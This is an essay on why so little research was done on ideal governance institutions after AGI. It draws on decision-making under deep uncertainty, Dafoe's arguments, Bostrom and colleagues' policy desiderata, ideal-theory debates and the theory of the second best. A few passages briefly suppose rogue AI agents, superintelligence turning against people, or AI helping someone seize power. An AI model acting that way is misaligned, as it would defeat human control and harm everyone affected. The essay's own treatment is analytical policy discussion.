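Planners in other fields also have to act without reliable probabilities. They call uncertainty "deep" when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to results. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed asking which actions today would be consistent with people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Analysts using their approach simulate a policy in a very large number of plausible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends such methods for times when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised, and AI fits that description fairly well.

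In one application, described in Helgeson (2018), *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, David Groves and Robert Lempert compared 24 strategies for supplying water to coastal southern California, using a model of urban water demand with 16 uncertain inputs. They started with the strategy that looked best on the state's projections and simulated the years 2000 to 2030 under 500 combinations of inputs. They counted the strategy as a failure whenever another would have cost less by more than a set amount, a test of regret. An algorithm then searched for what the failures had in common. It found two clusters that contained 75% of them and could be described with only three of the 16 inputs, including population growth. In one cluster demand grew too fast for the planned supply, and in the other the region had paid for water it did not need. The planners learned which conditions to watch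 for without having to agree on how likely they were.

Climate researchers have gone further by varying the model itself. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from the published literature and derived a candidate policy from each. It averaged over uncertain parameters within each structure, as is usual, but ranked the policies across structures by minimax regret because there were no credible probabilities for the structures. The two rules in the table can therefore be used together, each for the kind of uncertainty it suits.

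All of this requires a model that turns a choice into a result, a list of options, and a score for the results. Research on ideal governance had none of these in usable form. The model was the hardest to supply. Climate researchers could take 100 structures from the literature, but governance researchers had no comparable stock of models for calculating how a charter would affect the people living under it. MacInnes and colleagues modeled competition between societies years later, but even their model can't be used to determine whether a two-thirds vote would work better than a veto. A researcher could invent scores instead, as in the table, but the winner would then mostly reflect the researcher's guesses. People also didn't agree on what a good result would be.

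A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests generating thousands of AI scenarios by computer and looking for policies that perform well in almost all of them. This would help with questions for which a rough model exists, such as how the supply of chips affects the number of leading developers. For designing a constitution, thousands of scenarios are not much more useful than a few until somebody can say how the constitution would perform in any one of them.

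The list of options was much easier to supply. Helgeson points out that the standard rules for choosing under uncertainty apply only once someone has specified the available actions, the possible states of the world and the consequences. Much of the applied work goes into specifying these, and it can start from a single rough option. For example, researchers studying Boston's reservoirs started with the existing system and calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push its reliability below 95%. This didn't require a climate forecast.

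A researcher could have analysed an inspection treaty in the same way, by asking how small or well hidden a secret AI project would have to be for inspectors to miss it. The answer would have been useful under each of Dafoe's perspectives in which states might cheat. Uncertainty about the future is therefore a good explanation for why nobody could recommend a best institution, but a weaker explanation for why so few people drafted institutions for others to criticise.

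### The case against blueprints

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe regarded the international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field, but predicted that any attempt to write a blueprint for it many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". Too much could vary, including the strength of governments, the nature of the danger, whether people recognised it, and the points at which anyone could control AI research. Two years earlier he had compared ideal governance to drawing up the master plan of a new city. The two statements are compatible, because his earlier agenda asked for principles and desirable features as well as plans, and the prediction concerned only one problem. But a young researcher looking for a topic could reasonably have taken the prediction as advice to choose something else.

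Dafoe supported it with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their effects on world politics. He was right about the general problem more than three decades before anyone had to solve it, and his work helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see early on that only global control could prevent a catastrophically dangerous arms race.

When governments did try to establish international control, in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things Wells could not have known. Dafoe lists espionage, the technical details of making atomic weapons, the rules of the new United Nations, public opinion, commercial interest in nuclear energy, and bargaining between the United States and the Soviet Union over everything from Eastern Europe to the bomb. The outcome also depended on individuals. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report,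 relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost prevented it. Bernard Baruch turned the proposal into the Baruch Plan and, in Dafoe's view, argued for it badly.

This history shows that a detailed plan from 1913 would have needed rewriting, but it is less clear that uncertainty is what makes plans fail. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was written when it was already known that the bomb worked and which country had it, and its proposal still failed, mostly for political reasons. Dafoe mentions no detailed charter from the years between Wells and Hiroshima, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have helped. Groves or Baruch might have found it harder to push aside negotiators who had spent a decade arguing over drafts. The history is better evidence for Dafoe's practical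 advice, which was to have experts on many subjects ready, able to adapt what they know to the situation and trusted by the people making the decisions.

### What planning can still achieve

Dafoe still valued planning, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He said his own work on international control had taught him a great deal that was hard to write down but that he could apply to whatever situation arose. He thought most of the value of governance research lay in this competence and the people who had it, rather than in written answers.

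Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour sessions of an exercise called "Day After AGI" in a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part. Each session uses one of nine crisis scenarios, which include economic disruption, rogue AI agents and geopolitical flashpoints. Girven describes the purpose as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercise plausibly helps people notice which powers and procedures they would lack in a crisis, but two hours is only enough time to make an emergency decision, not to design the institutions that come afterwards.

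The argument from competence justifies planning in general more than it justifies work on ideal governance. Someone who studies export controls or current arms agreements also gains experience, and produces immediately useful work. But the argument helps explain why so little appeared in print, since a researcher who expects the written plan to be worthless has little reason to finish and publish it.

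A more direct reply to Dafoe's prediction is that some designs suit many worlds. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and that leave decision-makers as many long-term options as possible. Their strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Keeping options open is attractive when nobody knows which of 27 worlds is coming, but it postpones the choice of institutions. Dafoe's early commitment to share future wealth is closer to a design that suits many worlds, because it does not depend on how soon AGI arrives or what kind of system it is.

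Institutions can also adapt. Helgeson describes an adaptive plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, which wanted to grow despite uncertain air traffic and changing winds. A new runway was certain to bring noise, so the plan included insulation or compensation for residents from the start. The airport's main airline might move its hub to Paris, so managers were to attract other carriers. They would also monitor conditions and respond when these passed thresholds set in advance. For example, if aircraft emissions rose by more than 10%, landing fees for the dirtiest planes would go up.

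An AGI charter could work similarly, with light inspection at first and a power to halt projects that takes effect once AI systems pass a measured level of ability. It would have coped with the surprises that Todd records, because the trigger is a level of ability rather than a date. It would do badly if AI went from human level to far beyond it in only weeks, since the oversight body might still be arguing about the measurement when that happened. It would also depend on the leading developer accepting tighter rules just when it had become strong enough to refuse them.

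## Why there was no agreed standard for comparing designs

People disagree about what institutions are for, so a researcher couldn't say which charter was best even if they could foresee which world was coming and work out exactly what every charter would do in it.

### Where the facts run out

Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy, and an example with invented numbers shows how far research could resolve it. Under one charter, a world authority can search any data centre and halt any project. Over the next century, this leaves a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and a 10% chance that a dictator permanently captures the authority. Under the other charter, states stay independent and bind themselves by treaty, which leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of permanent dictatorship.

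Suppose everyone accepts these four figures. Let r be the badness of permanent dictatorship as a fraction of the badness of the catastrophe. The expected losses, in hundredths of a catastrophe, are:

World authority: 2 + 10r

Treaty: 6 + 2r

The authority is better if r is below 0.5, and the treaty is better if r is above it. Someone who puts r at 0.2 gets a loss of 4 for the authority and 6.4 for the treaty, and so picks the authority. Someone who puts r at 0.8 gets losses of 10 and 7.6, and so picks the treaty.

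The four percentages are the only factual part of the comparison. Historians' accounts of life under dictators might change somebody's r, but two people who know all of this history can still weigh it differently. Some people would also reject the formula itself. Someone who thinks nobody may search another person's property without consent would object to the authority even if no dictator ever captured it.

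That objection concerns procedure rather than outcomes. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging global AI rules on both, using ideals such as democracy and justice. It found that existing scholarship was mainly descriptive or policy-oriented. So five years after Dafoe's agenda, researchers had done little of the work that might have produced competing standards, let alone an agreed one.

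### The vector field approach

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to get around the disagreement in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century. They then asked how its arrival should change the priorities of people who start from different ethical theories, without defending or assuming any one theory.

A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way a person who holds that position should move. For example, someone who now gives economic equality an emphasis of X should give it an emphasis of f_Y(X) in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring. The function f_Y might add the same amount to everyone's X, or it might change which kinds of inequality people should worry about. The method is only useful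 if f_Y follows some pattern across positions. If each ideology needed its own answer, f_Y would be just a lookup table, and people would have to go back to arguing about which ideology is right.

Bostrom and colleagues find some patterns and express them as twelve desiderata, or qualities that deserve more weight than they get in ordinary policy.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
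| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
| | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and conditions that encourage caution |
| | Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures in time, if only they would prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination |
| | Non-turbulence | Little loss from chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
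| | Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny fraction of resources for values that are cheap to satisfy |
| | Continuity | Order, and no needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | As little mistreatment of sentient digital minds as possible |
| | Population policy | Coordination and foresight in creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers with uncommon amounts of all three |
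| | Speed and decisiveness | The ability to decide and act globally in time, or to slow AI down |
| | Adaptability | Rules and norms that can change to fit new circumstances |

Dafoe's agenda repeats this list but leaves out the two items on population.

The argument for epsilon-magnanimity (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity) starts from how rich the world might become. A guaranteed income of $40,000 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost about $304 trillion a year, more than twice what the world produced. If output grew to about $6 quadrillion, which takes around six doublings, the same income would cost 5% of it. People who oppose a basic income today because of its cost would then have far less reason to do so. An extremely rich state could provide everyone in the world with an excellent quality of life by giving away 0.1% of its output.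 The difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter a great deal, much more than the difference between 0.1% and 1%. People with very different politics should therefore care more than they do now about ensuring that the powerful are not completely selfish.

This is a good argument, but it only covers values that few people would oppose if they cost nothing. A libertarian who thinks taxation is theft has no reason to change position. A small share of world output also can't satisfy a country that does not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

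Conditional stabilisation is a desideratum that responds to the danger that superintelligence might help someone invent a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing this could take surveillance and restraint of a kind that no government now attempts, so anyone who wants humanity to survive would have more reason than today to want a workable way to intervene. Bostrom and colleagues mention intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Even people who doubt the danger can accept the desideratum, because it applies only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. But the means of stabilisation are dangerous in themselves, and somebody has to build them before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

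Continuity favors the opposite. Bostrom and colleagues worry that automated security would let rulers govern without public support, and they think most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. So people should put more emphasis on spreading power as well as on preventing catastrophe.

The method has no rule for what to do when these aims conflict. In the example of the two charters, suppose one person gives preventing catastrophe an emphasis of 10 and preventing dictatorship 2, while another gives them 10 and 8. Their values of r are 0.2 and 0.8. If superintelligence doubles every emphasis, the ratios don't change and the two people still disagree. If it adds 3 to every emphasis, the ratios become about 0.38 and 0.85, and they still choose different charters. If it adds 10, the ratios become 0.6 and 0.9, and both choose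 the treaty. The result depends on how far people should move, but Bostrom and colleagues specify only the directions in which they should move.

The paper describes the field as metaphorical or qualitative and allows that its list may be incomplete. It leaves concrete proposals to further research and adds that they would probably have to be tailored to particular actors. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, expresses puzzlement about the paper's purpose and how much of what matters its list covers. The list works best as a checklist. It would expose a charter that gave nothing to the people it put at risk, but it can't rank two charters that each fail on a different item.

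### Whether designers need a picture of the ideal

Political philosophers have never agreed on a standard of justice either, yet they have written a great deal about just institutions, so the lack of a standard can't by itself explain why so few people worked on ideal governance. A more discouraging possibility is that knowing what the best institutions would be would not help anyone choose among the available ones. Philosophers have debated this since the mid-2000s.

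John Rawls made the classic case for starting with the ideal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he looked for the principles that would govern a perfectly just society, assuming that nearly everyone complied with them and that conditions were reasonably favourable. He thought this "ideal theory" had to come before "nonideal" theory, which deals with existing injustice, because reformers would otherwise have no systematic way to think about that injustice. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett, 2026), a survey of the debate, considers whether a theory of perfect justice can serve as a benchmark for comparing societies, a target for long-term reform, or a way to judge how to respond to injustice.

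Dafoe mostly wanted a target, but ranking two charters calls for a benchmark.

Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that an account of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real options. It isn't necessary because, in an example of Sen's that Kamm recounts in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, we can judge whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be. It isn't sufficient because someone who is certain that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world still doesn't know how to rank the other two. Measuring how close each option comes to the ideal may not help either, since a person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture, even though the mixture has more red in it.

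Sen also accepts incomplete rankings, which would have been useful for research on ideal governance. A third charter with a 7% chance of catastrophe and an 11% chance of permanent dictatorship would be worse than both the authority and the treaty on both counts, so everyone who cares only about those two dangers could reject it, whatever their r. Researchers could have looked for such charters and discarded them without settling any dispute about values.

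In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defended Rawls by arguing that climbers who want to reach the highest peak need to know more than which nearby hill is taller, because the taller hill may lead them away from it. For Rawls, as *Justice in Theory and Practice* explains, nonideal theory looks for steps that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to lead towards justice, so it needs an ideal to aim for. This matters for AI because a charter that quickly improved safety might also entrench the people best placed to block a better one. But the argument depends on reformers being able to identify the ideal. If ideas about the best post-AGI institutions change every few years, reformers could spend decades pursuing one ideal after another. They might do better to choose reforms that keep later improvements possible, which is close to the recent idea of "viatopia".

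David Estlund defends ideals that people will predictably fail to live up to. *A Realistic Political Ideal* discusses one example, the Carens Market, an imaginary economy in which taxes leave everyone with the same income and people are supposed to work as hard as they would for private gain. Most would probably work less. Estlund says that this may be a reason not to set up the market, but that it does not refute the theory that people should comply with its rules. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if everyone knew it would be broken. This is a good defence of ideal theory as an account of what people owe one another, but it is less helpful for ideal governance, because Dafoe wanted arrangements that powerful states would have reason to keep.

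Pablo Gilabert thinks Sen draws the contrast too sharply. He argues that people need principles to compare real options, and that ambitious theories of justice are one source of them. What is feasible also changes, so people may have a duty to make a better arrangement possible later even if they can't have it now. One can reply that the comparison needs only the principles. The choice between the two charters was made with four percentages and a value for r, without describing a perfect world.

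*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees with him that theorists should shift their priorities towards changes that make the world more just. This is probably the most reasonable view of political philosophy, where Rawls's followers had produced a great deal of ideal theory. But it is a poor reason to avoid research on ideal governance after AGI, because there was hardly any such research to shift away from.

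People can also cooperate without settling their differences. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) recommends incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One government might accept data centre inspections because it fears extinction, and another because it fears a rival will dominate the world. Berg proposes combining such agreements with an ideal theory that does not claim to be complete, because reformers without any ideal run into the problem of the second best.

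### The theorem of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, economists at the London School of Economics, published "The General Theory of Second Best" in 1956. According to Gradoz's *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (2025), Lipsey had noticed while reading about customs unions that several economists were discovering the same theorem in different forms. Lancaster had wondered why people so stressed meeting some of the conditions for an optimum when they could never meet them all.

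Their theorem concerns cases in which the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one condition cannot be met, the best remaining outcome generally requires departing from the others too, even though they could still be met. Gradoz gives the example of a cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate for a chocolate cake. The cook should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

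One condition for maximising welfare in a simple competitive economy is that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. Taxes break this condition. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng’s Third-Best Theory*, considers an economy with three goods, X, Y and Z, that count equally towards welfare. X has no tax, and Y has a 10% tax that nobody can remove. If Y had no tax, the best tax on Z would be zero. But the tax on Y pushes people towards the other two goods, and leaving Z untaxed makes them buy too much Z relative to Y. The best tax on Z is therefore 4.6%, and abolishing any tax on Z of up to 9.6% makes people worse off. If the tax on Y is 100%, abolishing any tax on Z of up to 61% makes people worse off.

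The same thing can happen with institutions. Suppose the best design for governing AI combines inspectors who can enter any data centre, a world body that can halt projects, and a court that can remove the body's leaders. The table, again using invented numbers, shows some combinations of these parts and the expected loss from each for someone who puts r at 0.5.

| Parts adopted | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of permanent dictatorship | Expected loss |
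|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 11 |
| Inspectors | 7% | 4% | 9 |
| World body | 8% | 12% | 14 |
| Inspectors and world body | 2% | 30% | 17 |
| All three | 2% | 4% | 4 |

If the great powers refuse to accept the court, a negotiator trying to stay as close as possible to the best design will adopt the other two parts, inspectors and a world body. That is worse than adopting nothing, because only the court made it safe to give the world body so much power. The best remaining choice is inspectors alone. The size of this mistake also depends on values. At an r of 0.2, inspectors and a world body have an expected loss of 8, which is better than the 10.4 for adopting nothing but slightly worse than the 7.8 for inspectors alone.

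Researchers who design ideal institutions should therefore check how each part would work if others were missing before recommending it separately. Treaties often lose articles in negotiation, so a useful charter would come with an explanation of which articles depend on others. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from institutions to the abstract principles behind them. A principle in the best set may be the wrong one to follow when people cannot satisfy the rest.

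The theorem does not imply that partial adoption always does harm, since inspectors alone are an improvement in the table, nor does it favour inaction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know very little about a market should apply the first-best rule anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions support keeping the status quo, whatever it is, and that more realistic assumptions support no general rule. Choosing well requires knowledge of the particular case. Economists have acquired some by studying real markets and estimating how a change in one affected another, and *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) describes how Arnold Harberger's approach brought second-best analysis into the cost–benefit evaluation of public programmes. Designers of post-AGI institutions cannot study the parts of a charter in this way.

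The ideal design is also useful when people can't have all of it. At an r of 0.5, the expected loss is 9 with inspectors alone and 4 with the full design, so the great powers' refusal to accept a court raises the expected loss by 5. Negotiators would want to know that figure before they gave up on the court, and they can't calculate it unless someone has worked out the full design.

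## Who would use the research, and whether it could wait

In 2018, no government was negotiating over a shared AGI project, so a researcher with a full design would have had nobody to send it to.

### From a written design to a decision

A governance design changes events only if somebody writes it, somebody with power reads it while the matter is still undecided, other powerful people then adopt it, and the new institution survives long enough to do its work.

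In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led that grantmaking, describes a 1991 case in which all of this happened. The Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar scheme. After the meeting, Carter stayed to draft a bill with three of the staff, and by Nunn's account the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks. By 2013 the resulting programme, which Congress had revised several times, had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

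The report was good, but luck also helped. The two senators who read it already wanted a plan, and the Soviet collapse meant that they needed it that autumn.

Few people worked on ideal governance, but a more serious problem was probably that nobody knew who would use the research or when. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) guessed who would make the most important decisions: technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps a few chip firms. He expected an "AI crunch time" for these decisions, which would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. A researcher could therefore name the likely readers' employers, but not their offices, who they would be, or the decade in which they would need the work. Officials who expect to change jobs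 in three years have little use for a constitution that might be needed in thirty years. No design got far enough to show whether the great powers would adopt it or whether it would survive.

The chances of the steps multiply, so one unlikely step limits how much work on the others can help. Suppose a good design has a 2% chance of reaching a powerful reader at the right moment, then a 50% chance of being adopted, and then a 50% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of making a difference is 0.5%. A better text might raise the chance of adoption to 75%, but the overall chance would rise only to 0.75%. Raising the chance of reaching a powerful reader at the right moment to 50% would instead bring the overall chance to 12.5%.

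An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Carving up the future*, accepts that outsiders are unlikely to write future treaties and constitutions. It recommends that they draft "seed documents" now, whose wording might later be used in treaties, company charters or the specifications that tell AI systems how to behave. Drafting one takes little effort and doesn't require a particular reader in advance, but someone involved in writing the final text has to know that it exists. Carter's ideas, for example, became law partly because Carter helped to draft the bill.

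### Written answers and other assets

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe proposed a two-stage model of how research has an impact. Research first produces assets, which people later use to make important decisions. These people might be AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. The assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared sense of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get advisers a hearing.

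In what Dafoe called the *product model*, most of the value of research comes from its written answers to specific questions. This model suits work like the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what the product is for. In the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from the growth of the field. Research brings in experts from other disciplines, teaches the people who do it, gives standing to those with thoughtful views, and helps junior researchers train and find jobs. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. He thought the product made up a larger share of the value in AI safety, though still less than half. He offered no calculation for either figure, and as the director of a research centre he had some reason to favour growing the field. But his general point is plausible for a subject so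 young that most of its papers would soon be out of date.

If the estimate is right, the lack of readers explains less than it seems to. Suppose an ordinary AI governance project is worth 100, with 20 coming from the paper and the rest from building the field. A study of ideal institutions that nobody in power ever reads loses the 20, but it is still worth 80 if it builds the field as well as other projects do. Few funders would abandon a whole branch of research over a fifth of its value.

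The study's other assets were probably smaller too, because work on current policy builds experience and also brings contacts in government. If a study of ideal institutions yields 30 of the other assets instead of 80, it is worth less than a third of an ordinary project, which is a much better reason to choose another topic.

Dafoe allowed in a note that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and requires a written solution. His extreme case was drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though he thought the drafters' unwritten knowledge would be critical even then. A draft charter therefore has little value as a product while the founding is far off, but becomes very valuable when the founders start writing.

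Training people first and leaving the writing for later would be hard, because people learn to draft mostly by drafting. Dafoe himself thought that a field might grow best if researchers still aimed at good written work. He compared this to government support for basic science, where officials choose projects on their merits but justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses it produces. On this view, somebody should have been writing charters in 2018, even ones that would never be used, so that a few people would be good at it by the time it mattered.

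### Intermediate goals and sign uncertainty

Funders who can't tell which final arrangement would be best can pursue an intermediate goal, which is a nearer aim, such as a particular regulation, that they expect to improve the eventual outcome.

Often nobody knows whether reaching the goal would do good or harm, let alone how much. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty". He gave the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Similarly, faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, because growth leaves more to share, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

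He showed with a simple example why a funder should care. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

or one unit for every $25,000. Another grant has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20

Each unit now costs $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much as the first. If the chance of harm were 40%, the second grant's expected value would be zero. A funder that requires at least 30 units per million dollars will make the first grant and refuse the second.

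Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Powerful new institutions are especially prone to it. A campaign for the world authority in the earlier example could do great harm if a dictator took control of that authority.

A study of the authority is much safer than a campaign, because it does harm only if somebody acts on its mistakes. Uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm is itself a reason to fund such studies. If research could identify in advance when the second grant would do harm, the funder could withhold it in those cases, and the expected value would return to 40.

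Open Philanthropy funded research on which goals were worth pursuing, but progress was slow. By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing the question with experienced people in the field. He reported very little consensus about which goals would do more good than harm, or even about whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people now had views.

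He also found it hard to define projects that outsiders could do usefully, since people approach a question differently depending on whether they have the very long run in mind. That made it harder to recruit scholars of constitutions, as Dafoe hoped to do. A specialist in federalism could write an excellent paper on AI regulators in Germany and India, but a funder would learn nothing about AGI from it.

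Some of the disagreement about whether particular goals were good or bad was about what future to aim for. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates nine broad visions of how the transition to advanced AI could go well. Some goals are more valuable in some visions than in others. For example, widening the American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

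Funders of AI governance hesitated to support goals when they didn't know whether achieving them would do good or harm. That depended partly on which institutions people should aim for, which hardly anyone was studying. More research on ideal governance would not have fully resolved the uncertainty, since people also disagree about ideals, but it could have identified goals that help under most of them.

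In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird wrote to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance and concerned with its long-term side, and 107 (47%) replied. This was for Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Räuker and Aird asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what other goals they would suggest, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI.

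They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. This came close to a question about ideal governance, but it was about the transition at least as much as the institutions that would follow.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT, and Rethink Priorities later conceded in a comment that events since then had opened opportunities for policy and left the report with some odd omissions. At first Aird and Räuker shared the results only with people who asked. By July 2023 so many had asked that they apparently hit the limit on individual sharing, and Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link. The list was useful for newcomers, and two training programmes put the report on their reading lists. But a poll can establish only which goals experts favour. A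 funder can't learn from it who is right when the experts disagree because they don't know how the world works.

### The argument for waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) set out the general case for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He wrote that people are "nearsighted" about time because a distant danger is hard to see clearly. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI, only to learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

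AI strengthens the case for waiting. Later researchers will know more about the world they are designing for, and they may also have machines that can quickly compare thousands of draft constitutions. The strongest version of the argument is that early work on institutions is almost pointless. If superintelligent AI turns against people, no charter will matter, and if it does what people want, they can ask it to write one. On this view, today's researchers should work on making AI safe instead.

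However, the advice to wait depended on AGI being decades away. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. Anyone who now expects AGI within a few years has very little time left for the postponed research.

Ord also listed kinds of work that people should do early, including tasks whose stages have to follow one another, as when builders must finish one storey before starting the next. He was least sure of this reason for starting early, since business examples suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Treaties take longer than most business projects. Governments have to agree on definitions, negotiate, ratify and hire inspectors, and using AI to draft the text faster does not make a parliament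 vote sooner.

Another is "course setting", by which Ord meant finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction. He thought that early work of this kind, or work that made the effort grow, could have ten times the value of the same work done later. Research on ideal governance is partly course setting. The voting rule for a particular agency can wait, but whether to aim for a world authority or a balance of independent powers affects which laws, alliances and companies people should support in the meantime. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to postpone the details but start early on the aims.

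It is hard to build a research movement without doing some of the research. A reader of Ord's essay replied in 2014 that a movement needs actual research to grow around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. People also learn things from concrete work that they would miss in abstract planning.

Others would prepare the decision-makers and leave the decision open. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, favours keeping options open, as Frelinger and Mueller do. He quotes *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, which proposes that governments build the capacity to decide well if important choices arise. But when a choice does arise, even a well-staffed agency will have to recommend something, and it will do that better if it has a few serious designs to choose from.

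### Choices that may come before the help

Leaving the research until AI can do it works only if the important decisions can also be postponed. AI good enough to help a general or a chief executive seize power may well arrive before AI that people trust to design a constitution. The new ruler would then control the better systems that came later, and would not have to use them to work out how to share power.

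Less dramatic choices could also come early. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects an interval between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, unless AI improves too quickly. In that interval, voters and politicians alarmed by economic disruption would be much more open to drastic measures, some prudent and some potentially disastrous. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough about the substance of these future questions, but that people can work now to shape the moment of decision. A minister who has to act within weeks will probably use whatever text is available, which may be a bad one if there are no good designs.

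Some agreements are possible only while the future is uncertain. Dafoe's two firms would agree to split a prize before either had won it, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the same argument about the United States and China with larger stakes. Each has an even chance of a decisive lead that would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. Suppose that each values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each country as a guaranteed

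√(10,000 × 1) = 100

An even split would guarantee 5,000, fifty times as much, so both countries should sign. As one country pulls ahead, the offer becomes less attractive to it, and it will refuse once its chance of winning reaches about 92%. Even far wiser researchers could not recover this deal later, because it depended on neither country knowing who would win.

Signing early does not ensure that anyone keeps the bargain. A country that became confident it could take everything would have a strong reason to break it, and nobody is strong enough to stop a great power from doing so. Forethought suggests keeping the two sides in balance as they grow, or having AI systems enforce the terms, but people would have to trust these arrangements before anyone had tested them.

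Institutions may also become harder to change. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists developments that could make choices extremely persistent. Besides the ultra-stable institutions already described, these developments include a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. He is not very confident that they will happen, but thinks several are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. If he is right, a good design that arrives after institutions have been chosen may be useless.

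A bad choice also does more harm if it persists, which is the best reason for caution about early agreements. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. Citizens who sign away part of a post-AGI fortune they can't imagine could make the same mistake, with no chance to earn back what they gave up.

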